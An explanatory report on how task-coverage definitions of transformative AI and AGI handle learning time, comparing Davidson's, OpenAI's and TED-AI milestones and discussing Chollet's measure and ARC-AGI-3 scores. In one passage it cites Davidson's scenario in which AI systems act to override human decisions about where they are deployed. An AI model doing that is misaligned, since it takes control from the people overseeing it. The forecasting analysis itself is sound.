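# Why task-coverage definitions of transformative AI can misdate takeoff

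## What are forecasters dating when they forecast transformative AI and takeoff?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters try to estimate when it will arrive and how fast events will move around that date. Many of them infer the arrival date from a forecast of task coverage instead of forecasting the change in the world directly. Task coverage is the share of human tasks, usually weighted by economic value, that AI can do as well as a human professional.

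The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most people who encountered this definition misunderstood how large a change it requires, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

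The AI Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Transformative AI* distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined by its capabilities, from transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", while other definitions require the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can. AI could be transformative without being general. Karnofsky imagined systems that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technology enormously while lacking many human abilities. Conversely, an AGI that never left its developer's laboratory might transform very little.

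An effect on the scale of the industrial revolution is hard to forecast. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it was far from obvious what a comparable change would amount to in practice. Karnofsky had already conceded that defining transformative AI by such an effect left a great deal to judgement, and offered a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. Or it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Forecasters can at least try to measure this last condition by counting jobs and wages. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting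 the detailed definition would quite likely meet the original one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other, so using the detailed definition in place of the original relies on a judgement that certain abilities would produce certain effects.

Economic growth is the obvious alternative measure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasters often take transformative AI to mean a tenfold acceleration in growth. Davidson (2023) considered a growth measure in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* but decided against it. Output is easy to measure, but AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed any effect on GDP. Counting tasks avoids that delay and fits economists' existing models of automation.

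The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Tasks, weights and jobs

In these models, a task is a piece of work that people now do and that a machine might do instead. Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes some of the work in manual trades, such as a plumber's visual processing, but not turning the wrench.

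Tasks differ enormously in value, so the number of tasks AI can do would be a poor measure of its economic impact. Suppose a clinic spends $60,000 a year on diagnosis, $30,000 on transcription and $10,000 on filing. AI that can transcribe and file covers two of the three tasks but only 40 percent of the work by value. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so AI that could take over 20 percent of that work by value would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

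Fixing the year keeps the list of tasks constant while the economy changes. Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, since new ones keep appearing and AI will help to create them. AI can therefore automate most of the tasks on an old list and still leave a great deal of work for humans. According to a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, people may already have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most of the population worked in agriculture, with methods that came nowhere near automating everything.

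In formal models the idea of a task becomes very bare. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, places every labour task on a line from 0 to 1, with simpler tasks near 0 and more complex ones near 1. How far along the line AI has got depends on effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that a more efficient method counts as more computation. Call this quantity C, and let T be the amount that suffices for essentially every task. Automation starts to rise from its initial share, f₀, when C is still Δ tenfold increases short of T. Between that point and T, the automated share is

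f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

If Δ is 4, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. The remaining tasks can be automated only with more compute, and the formula has no term for how long a finished system would need to learn them. Epoch AI itself calls the task space simple and static.

Researchers who study real occupations start from task lists, most often those in O\*NET, a database of American occupations, and then have to decide how much of a job each task makes up. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), some separate core from supplemental tasks, some ask a language model to estimate the hours, and some use survey answers about how often people perform each task. The decision matters because, as Bouquet (2026) objects, the usual measures lump together jobs that contain the same tasks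 but devote very different shares of work to them.

Even a perfectly weighted list of tasks would miss how the tasks in a job depend on one another. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a machine does nine of ten tasks perfectly and the tenth is done to half the proper standard, the output is worth half as much, even though coverage is 90 percent. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, indices that add up tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

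The order of the tasks AI can do also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can do it in one block with neighbouring steps. AI that can do steps two, three and four of a process can complete them without interruption, while AI that can do steps two, four and six must hand the work back to a person each time, even though both cover three steps. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) concludes that scores which treat tasks as independent will be systematically wrong about which jobs are at risk. These results are mostly theoretical and do not show how large the error is across a whole economy, but they are reason enough not to take 50 percent task coverage to mean that AI could replace half of all workers.

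### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly useful to matching, then surpassing, humans. To measure its speed, a forecaster needs the time between two milestones. Davidson chose AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks (20%-AI) and AI that could readily automate all of them (100%-AI), where "readily" allows up to a year for profitable changes to workflows.

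Davidson calls the starting figure fairly arbitrary. One isolated success, such as driving, might bring AI to 5 percent, and by 50 percent its effects might already be roughly transformative. Other writers measure a different interval. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, which Davidson expects to take less than a year.

In 2023 Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions. The median run reached 100%-AI in 2043. The median takeoff lasted about three years, but a tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. Sarma and colleagues document that forecasters using several methods have since moved their AGI dates earlier.

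Takeoff can last longer even when 100%-AI arrives earlier. In Davidson's model, this happens if 20%-AI turns out to be easier to build than expected while the difficulty of building 100%-AI stays the same. Takeoff lasts longer because it begins much sooner, and 100%-AI arrives earlier because the weaker systems speed up research along the way.

Both of Davidson's markers concern what AI could do, so they measure capabilities takeoff. Impact takeoff is the growth in what people actually use AI for, or in AI's effects on the world. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that going from 20%-AI to 100%-AI will take about three years, but that going from actual use of AI in 20 percent of economic tasks to use in more than 95 percent will take about ten. Use lags behind capability because new technologies spread slowly, workers and organisations facing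 replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. *Who Counts as Exposed?* mentions more mundane reasons why a suitable task may never go to AI, such as limited access, the cost of integration and low demand.

Some historical evidence supports a long lag. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories showing that productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. But they doubt that AI will follow the same schedule, since software spreads through existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Davidson's ten-year figure also assumes that AI does what people intend. If it does not, Davidson expects the order to reverse, with AI's impact rising suddenly once systems act to override human decisions about where to deploy them.

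A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events. Task-coverage definitions fit the researcher's forecast. Karnofsky's original definition, which refers to a transition in the world, is closer to the economist's.

### How current models get their skills

A task count treats an ability as something a system either has or lacks, regardless of how the system acquired it. The language models behind most current AI products are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model responds to the text it receives.

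Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text and they adjust its weights a little to reduce its errors. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of general skill this way. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earned higher scores. Developers increasingly look for gains in post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training, according to the international scientific assessment that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises.

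Both procedures make lasting changes to the model itself, whereas ordinary use does not normally alter its weights. Epoch AI makes the same distinction between training compute, which updates a model's weights, and inference compute, which runs the system once it exists. More inference compute can produce better answers. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger, though the model itself did not get better at mathematics.

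A model can still learn within a single context, meaning the instructions, documents and conversation it is given. If it is given an insurer's claims manual and three worked cases, it may handle a fourth correctly even though its training covered nothing about that insurer. The next session starts from the same weights, without the manual.

Saved notes are a partial remedy. Software around the model stores a summary of the insurer's procedure and adds it to later contexts. The notes last, but they stay outside the model, which has to reread them each time and benefits only from what was written down and retrieved. Putting the procedure into the model's weights requires retraining, for example on thousands of past claims. Someone must then collect the data, run the training and check that the model has kept its older skills.

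A new claims clerk gets better over the first few months without such arrangements. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for lasting improvement from experience during use. Sarma and colleagues describe a set of tests from 2025 that found critical deficits in the long-term memory of that year's models.

Counting the tasks an AI system can do measures its skills at the time of the count. The system's effect on the world over the following years also depends on how fast it gains new skills.

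## What do the milestone definitions count as being able to do a task?

A task count can reflect learning ability only if its definition gives a system time to learn before it has to perform. Of the definitions that forecasters use, one allows a year of preparation, another allows three months, and several mention no period. They also differ over which tasks count, how well AI must do them, and whether a single system must do them all.

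### From learning to lists of jobs

Early writers on AGI included learning in the definition. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that covers systems that both "can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the idea, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term AGI from 2002. Goertzel wanted a name that distinguished the field from narrow AI, meaning programs that could do only the one task their developers trained them for. His definition required a system to solve a variety of complex problems and to learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was created, so a large stock of initial skills would not be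 enough.

In 2008 Legg and Hutter characterised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This requires learning only implicitly: an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn how that environment works before it can do well there, and no set of prepared responses will cover a wide enough range of environments. Legg and Hutter did not adopt Goertzel's further requirement of self-understanding, since a machine might succeed without the mental processes that people use.

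Other researchers preferred to compare machines with human workers. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. This is close to task coverage, with jobs in place of tasks and no weighting by value. Breadth was an older idea. In 1947 Alan Turing described machines that could do any job a human computer could do, in a ten-thousandth of the time. But learning gradually stopped being a separate requirement.

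jasmi.news finds that definitions moved over the decades towards whatever was measurable, practical and achievable, and mentions the suspicion that AI companies have watered them down to suit their products. One extreme case is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly treated AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could reach $100 billion in profits. That criterion mentions no ability at all.

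It was also reasonable to think that a list of jobs would be enough. jasmi.news calls human-level performance a clear proxy for learning and generalisation, and this holds for people because someone who can keep accounts, translate Portuguese and service a pump must have learned each skill within a few decades. Legg, too, later moved towards human benchmarks, saying in 2023 that people are the most natural reference point for measuring a task's complexity. The proxy is weaker for AI because developers can train a model on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its long list of skills may reflect the amount of training more than how quickly it would learn the next skill.

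Some recent definitions do not rely on tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. But the forecasts discussed here mostly give dates for tasks or jobs.

### Breadth and transfer

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) calls the two approaches task-breadth and task-transfer definitions. A task-breadth definition requires that a system can perform any intellectual task a human can perform. A task-transfer definition requires that it can learn any intellectual task a human can learn, given a reasonable amount of experience. If an AI system knows nothing of Danish inheritance law, that is a gap in its abilities under a breadth definition, but under a transfer definition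 it is a gap only if the system would still fail after reading the statutes and working through some cases.

Kriuk finds faults in both breadth and transfer definitions. An evaluator can test for breadth by writing down tasks, but the list never ends, and it is unclear what performing "comparably to a competent human" means from one task to the next. A very large collection of narrow skills might also come close to meeting the definition without being what it was meant to describe. With transfer definitions, it is unclear what counts as learning a new task: reading instructions in a prompt, fine-tuning (further training an existing model on examples of the task), or training the model all over again. If a model's original training was broad enough, it may also seem to learn a task when it has already been trained on something very similar.

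Kriuk would instead call a system narrow if someone outside it has to adapt it whenever circumstances change. By this definition, today's language models are mostly narrow, because people write their prompts, choose their fine-tuning data and decide which documents they retrieve.

This test is stricter than a forecaster needs. If a small team of engineers could bring a model up to professional standard in almost any job within a month, the economic consequences would be enormous, even though the model had not adapted itself. The number of engineers is limited, so a forecaster still has to estimate how much help a system needs, but a system that needs help can still qualify.

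A system's time to competence on a task it cannot yet do is how long it takes, with whatever help it needs, to reach professional level. The adaptation window is the time a definition allows for training and setup before a task counts as one the AI can do. Under a breadth definition with no window, only present skills count. As the window grows to weeks, months or years, the definition becomes more like a transfer definition, so the two kinds differ in degree.

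### The main definitions side by side

OpenAI's charter, which METR dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2023 survey of AI researchers used two milestones, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project quotes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). High-level machine intelligence is "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task", and full automation of labour is "all human occupations becoming fully automatable". Davidson defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

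Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) has the highest standard. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* (Greenblatt, 2024) introduced the term, and the AI Futures Project adopted it with a more detailed test.

| Definition | Tasks that count | Level required | One system for all? | Time for training or setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not specified | None stated |
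| High-level machine intelligence (2023 survey) | Every possible task | Better than humans, unaided | Not specified | None stated |
| Full automation of labour (2023 survey) | All human occupations | Enough to automate the occupation fully | Not specified | None stated, but "automatable" suggests some |
| Davidson's AGI | About 100% of cognitive tasks | Human professional | No | Up to a year, if profitable |
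| TED-AI, Greenblatt's wording | Virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely | Better than top experts, at least twice as fast, at no more than five times the cost | Not specified | None stated |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project's test | 95% of remote jobs in the US | Enough to automate the job fully | Yes, in many copies | Three months, with a large technology company's resources |

The definitions differ in the tasks they cover more than their similar phrasing suggests. "Every possible task" includes physical work and things nobody is paid to do. Davidson excludes physical work but includes the thinking that goes into it, while Greenblatt counts only what someone could do remotely. The charter's definition is the loosest. As Sarma and colleagues observe, it does not specify which work qualifies or what "most" means, and if "most" means just over half, AI could meet the definition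 while being unable to do nearly half of all valuable work.

Two surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" differently. The older one, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, defined it as AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The later survey's definition requires AI to be better than humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues use both definitions in the same work, although a system could meet the older standard long before the newer one.

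The human competitor's level and training also matter. A professional has usually spent years preparing for the job. The AI Futures Project makes this explicit in its definition of superintelligence, where the "median professional" is what the median professional would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained professionally for the task. The human has therefore had all the job-specific training they need, but if a definition gives AI no window for such training, the AI has only the training its developers happened to provide beforehand.

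Whether one system must do everything also affects how much learning a definition requires. Davidson's AGI may be one generally capable system or many narrow ones working together, and he thinks the takeoff model fits the second reading better. On that reading, coverage can rise because developers keep adding narrow systems, even if none of them could learn anything outside its own field. The AI Futures Project's test is harder to pass by adding narrow systems, because one system must be able to automate 95 percent of the jobs. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the AI-relevant computing power in the US.

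Davidson separates the ability to do a task from the supply of computing power. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, AGI needs only the ability to perform any cognitive task, but 100%-AI also requires enough computing power to run a replacement for everyone now doing those tasks.

The survey phrases are unclear about time for training. "Unaided" presumably means that nobody helps the machine while it works. It can hardly exclude earlier help, since people train every machine, but it leaves open whether a machine that needs another month of training already qualifies. "Automatable" is looser, because an occupation may be automatable before anyone has built the machine that will do it. Sarma and colleagues take full automation of labour to require economic deployment as well as capability, but "automatable" covers work that machines could take over, whether or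 not they have done so.

The respondents may not have paid close attention to such details. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every possible task should be able to take over every occupation. Yet the median dates for the two milestones were almost 70 years apart. This makes it risky to infer from the respondents' answers what they assumed about training time.

### What "readily" allows

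Davidson is the most explicit about preparation. In his definition, AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes needed to use it, and could complete those changes within a year if they prioritised them.

For example, a hospital might give its billing work to an AI system that understands medical billing in general but has never seen the hospital's contracts with insurers. At first the system gets most claims wrong. Engineers connect it to the hospital's records, add the contracts to its instructions and arrange for staff to check doubtful claims. After five months it is as accurate as the people who used to do the work. A count of current skills would leave this task out until the five months were over, but Davidson's definition includes it from the first day if the savings justify the cost.

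The task counts even if the hospital never begins. Davidson separates the necessary lag, here five months, from the actual lag, which also depends on how eager organisations are to use AI. Only the necessary lag must be under a year. That is enough time to connect software and retrain staff, but not to reorganise how the work is done. The companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, says that the tasks within a job are entangled and arranged for one person who knows the full context, and that restructuring work so that machines can take over part of it typically takes decades. A task that AI could do only after such a restructuring therefore does not count as one it can readily do.

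Davidson does not say whether "engineering" includes further training of the model. The term could cover only the software and instructions around a finished model, or it could also cover fine-tuning on the organisation's own records, which changes the model's weights. Including fine-tuning seems the most natural reading, since adapting a model to its users' data is an ordinary engineering job. Building a new model should not count, because then the definition would no longer describe what existing AI can do.

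If that is right, Davidson's definition already includes a good deal of what an AI has yet to learn. An AI that knows nothing about a job but could do it well after ten months of fine-tuning counts as able to do it now. So does one that would learn the job in ten weeks by working alongside the staff, since a trial period is a change to the workflow. Even a system with very few current skills could meet the definition of AGI if organisations could profitably bring it up to standard on everything else within the year.

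The length of this allowance is not entirely clear. Davidson's report allows changes that organisations could make "within 1 year", which is calendar time, while a note in the companion post on takeoff speeds allows less than a year "of work" on engineering and workflows. The difference matters for a system that needs a great deal of help to learn a task. If twenty engineers worked on it for six months, they would put in ten years of work, so the project would pass the report's version but fail a literal reading of the post's. Davidson probably intended no difference, as another note in the same post returns to "within 1 year".

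The profit condition limits the amount of help in a different way. Suppose 40 specialist inspectors earn $90,000 each, or $3.6 million a year in total. Adapting an AI system to their work costs $6 million, and running it costs $1.6 million a year. The employer saves $2 million a year and recovers the cost of adaptation after three years. That is a good investment if the inspection rules stay the same for a decade, but not if they change every two years and engineers have to start again each time. AI that learned new rules cheaply from experience would be profitable either way. AI that learns well is therefore more likely to meet the condition, especially for work that few people do or that changes often. Davidson gives no payback period, so it is unclear how far ahead an employer should look.

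A profitability requirement can also exclude tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that AI labour might be so valuable elsewhere that it would make sense to leave people in some of their old jobs, even if AI could easily learn them. The same reader thought a one-year allowance was too long because the milestones of interest may be only months apart. This is a drawback, since AI that qualifies in January may not be able to do some of the work until December, and by then developers may have replaced it with something much better.

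### How much time TED-AI gets

Greenblatt's original definition has no such clause. The reader's main complaint was about engineers deep in the supply chain for AI chips, who know their own operations in detail. AI might need a month of learning and help from those engineers before it could take over such a job. Taken strictly, the definition would then put the milestone far later than the point at which AI seemed as capable as a top expert and beat people at all the most important tasks.

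Greenblatt agreed that the post had left this underspecified, and described TED-AI as AI that an employer would prefer to any human expert, setting aside narrow job-specific experience. The intended meaning was closer to "readily automatable". This meets the reader's objection, but it doesn't specify how quickly the AI must acquire the job-specific experience. Read literally, the definition would include a system that could never acquire it.

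Greenblatt does allow time for adaptation in another part of the post, which rates AI systems by how much they speed up the work of AI researchers. People get a reasonable period, such as six months, to integrate a system into their work, but nobody may fine-tune it further during that time. A six-month adaptation window could therefore mean very different things in two definitions, depending on whether the AI can also be trained during it.

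The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI three months to prepare, with the resources of a large technology company. It does not list what the preparation may involve, but such a company could collect data, fine-tune models and pay experts to correct the models' mistakes. This allows less time than Davidson's clause but much more help, and the preparation need not be profitable. A job that AI could learn only through a ten-week, $50 million training effort would count under this definition but might not count under Davidson's. If the AI instead needed eight months of cheap practice on the job, the job would count only under Davidson's definition.

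Sarma and colleagues describe TED-AI as including the ability to learn new skills and adapt flexibly to new situations. Neither Greenblatt's wording nor the AI Futures Project's mentions this. Their definitions might still imply it if learning counts as one of the "cognitive tasks", or because most jobs involve some learning. A consultant who works remotely has to understand each new client's business, so AI that could not do this would not have fully automated the job. The amount of learning required would then depend on how long the AI has to do the job. A week of standard assignments would require very little, while a year would bring new clients, software and rules. The definition allows three months for preparation but doesn't specify how long the trial lasts.

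*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) keeps the headline description of TED-AI as at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as government intervention. This condition affects when developers build the system, while the three months apply only once it exists.

Whether a task definition ignores learning therefore depends on the definition. The criticism applies fully to any count of current skills, and to the survey milestones if respondents read them as such counts. A critic of Davidson's AGI or the AI Futures Project's TED-AI would have to argue that the window is the wrong length or allows the wrong kind of help.

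### Coverage as a function of time

These differences are easier to see if coverage depends explicitly on the window. Give each task i a weight wᵢ, equal to its share of total economic value, so that the weights add up to 1. Let tᵢ be the system's time to competence on that task. It is zero if the system can already do the task, and infinite if no amount of training would be enough. Then

C(T) = the sum of wᵢ over all tasks for which tᵢ ≤ T

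C(T) is the weighted share of tasks whose time to competence is at most T. This notation is new to this report. C(0) is current coverage. C(T) never falls as T increases, and it can't exceed the share of tasks the system can learn at all.

Suppose the AI in the clinic described earlier could learn diagnosis in eight months. Transcription and filing made up 40 percent of the clinic's work by value and diagnosis made up the rest, so C(0) and C(6 months) are both 40 percent, and C(1 year) is 100 percent.

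The calculation treats each task separately and starts each time from the same system. Learning all of the tasks may take much longer than learning any one of them. If a company has 1,000 tasks for its AI to learn, each takes three months, and it can train for only ten at once, learning them all will take 25 years. Copies of an AI system can train in parallel, which removes the queue if there is enough computing power and human help. The help provided also has to be the same for every task, since a system that needs a year with one engineer might need only a month with fifty.

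In this notation, Davidson's AGI requires C(1 year) to be about 100 percent of cognitive tasks, and the profit condition limits the help. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI requires C(3 months) to be at least 95 percent, but counts remote jobs instead of value-weighted tasks. High-level machine intelligence, on its strictest reading, requires C(0) to be 100 percent of all tasks. The charter presumably requires C(T) to be more than 50 percent, but doesn't give a value for T.

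A hypothetical narrow fast learner can do 5 percent of tasks today and would reach professional level on each of the others after three months. A hypothetical broad slow learner can do 85 percent of tasks today but gains new skills only slowly or with much outside help, and would need three years to learn each of the rest.

| Adaptation window | Coverage of the narrow fast learner | Coverage of the broad slow learner |
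|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 85% |
| 1 month | 5% | 85% |
| 3 months | 100% | 85% |
| 1 year | 100% | 85% |
| 3 years | 100% | 100% |

With no window, the broad slow learner appears 17 times as capable as the narrow fast learner. With a one-year window, the narrow fast learner is ahead and, assuming the training is profitable, meets Davidson's definition of AGI, even though it can currently do only a twentieth of the work. The systems are the same in both rows. With a window of three years or more, the count no longer distinguishes them.

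A longer window can only add tasks to the count. It can therefore correct for overlooking the narrow fast learner, but it can't lower the broad slow learner's high score. Only a demanding threshold can keep that learner from qualifying. If "most" in OpenAI's charter means more than half, the broad slow learner qualifies at 85 percent, however short or long the window is. Davidson's definition excludes this learner because the threshold is close to 100 percent and the window is shorter than three years.

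The result can also depend heavily on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. If the narrow fast learner needed 13 months per task instead of three, C(1 year) would fall from 100 percent to 5 percent, and it would count as a very weak system under Davidson's definition. Coverage would not drop so sharply for real systems, since their times to competence would vary by task. But a definition with one window uses only one point on the curve, and two systems with the same coverage at that point may differ widely everywhere else.

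An evaluator can estimate C(0) by giving a system a sample of tasks and seeing which it can do. The rest of the curve depends on how long the system would take to learn the tasks it fails.

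## How is learning ability measured, and does it come apart from skill in real systems?

Timing how long an AI system takes to learn a real job is slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly looked for small tasks that are new to the system and that people can learn within minutes. They then compare how much practice the system and people need. Much of this work goes back to a definition of intelligence that François Chollet published in 2019.

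### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects to judging AI by its skill at a task its developers knew about beforehand, because they can produce that skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by training it on more data. One of his examples is a table that stores good responses to situations in a video game and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough entries, the table can master any game for which data is unlimited, but those entries don't help it play a different game.

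Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen scope of tasks. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through, so a system that only sometimes reaches the required skill scores lower.

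Chollet has to state the scope because he thinks no system is intelligent over all conceivable tasks. People, for example, easily find short routes on a map but do badly when asked for the longest one. His scope is the range of tasks that matter to people. A task's value is a weight that reflects its importance within that scope, much like the economic weights in a task count.

Chollet defines the remaining terms using the shortest computer program that would do the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant, new information the system receives in training, as a fraction of the program's length. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that the system must still work out, given its starting state and the simplest program that would have handled the training cases perfectly. If what worked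 in training also works afterwards, the difficulty is zero.

Suppose a hospital trains two systems to sort incoming referrals by urgency. Both start with priors of 0.2, train on the same old referrals and reach a skill of 0.9. New referrals differ enough from the old ones to make the generalization difficulty 0.5. The quick system absorbs what it needs on one pass through the referrals, so its experience is 0.3. The slow system needs many passes. Chollet counts information again if the system failed to absorb it earlier, and its experience adds up to 1.8. With a task value of 1, the scores are

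- quick system: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9
- slow system: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.225

A test of sorting alone would show no difference between the two systems, although one learns to sort referrals four times as efficiently as the other. A system whose programmers had written in all the sorting rules would score zero for learning efficiency, because it would not have to generalize.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real tasks, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. A more important limitation for forecasting is that the formula counts information rather than time. Chollet mentions time, computing power, energy and risk as other things an evaluator might want a system to use sparingly, but leaves them out of the formula. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, played the equivalent of 13,300 years of games against itself before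 it reached the top league. That is very inefficient by Chollet's measure, but it took far less calendar time because computers can play many games at once. A system that learns inefficiently can therefore still become competent quickly if data and computing power are plentiful.

Measurements of learning ability may also depend on what counts as the system. In one of Chollet's examples, the intelligent system is a network together with its training procedure, and the finished network is only a product of that system. Language models blur this distinction because a finished model can still learn within a context. An evaluator could therefore test either a developer's whole training operation or the model it releases, and might reach different conclusions about each.

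*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. Forecasters can leave the question open, because how quickly AI learns new work matters to them whether or not it is called intelligence.

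### Games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this definition. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. These tests have become less reliable measures of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of puzzles. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the correct colours for cells it had seen only as numbers, although the prompt neither mentioned the test nor gave the colour code.

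ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and gets no instructions. A model learns from its prompt little more than that it is playing a game and should win. The model has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then combine what it has learned to solve later, harder levels. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. They are meant to require only core knowledge, the basic assumptions about objects, physics, geometry and purposeful behaviour that some psychologists think people are born with. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately different from the public ones.

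The score depends on how many actions a system takes when it plays a game for the first time. Thinking between actions does not count. For each level, evaluators divide the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels carry more weight. A system that finished every game with twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25 percent, so the score is not the share of games a system can finish.

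The foundation reports that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The human baseline on a level is roughly the median among people who finished that level, which is a higher standard than the average participant's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

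At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, the highest of the four leading models on the official table. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, reached 7.78 percent on ARC Prize's list of results. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent. ARC Prize had time to test it only at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The same model ran in different software for each score.

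### What the model may remember

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, collects its moves, and controls what it can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two kinds. The standard harness carries forward the notes that the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

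For example, a model might work out after 30 moves that a door opens only when two blocks are the same colour. Both harnesses will keep this rule if the model writes it in its notes. Otherwise, the provider adapter may still preserve the reasoning behind it, but under the standard harness the model has to work it out again from whatever record it has. OpenAI found in July that the standard harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so some of the evidence for the rule could be lost.

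Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
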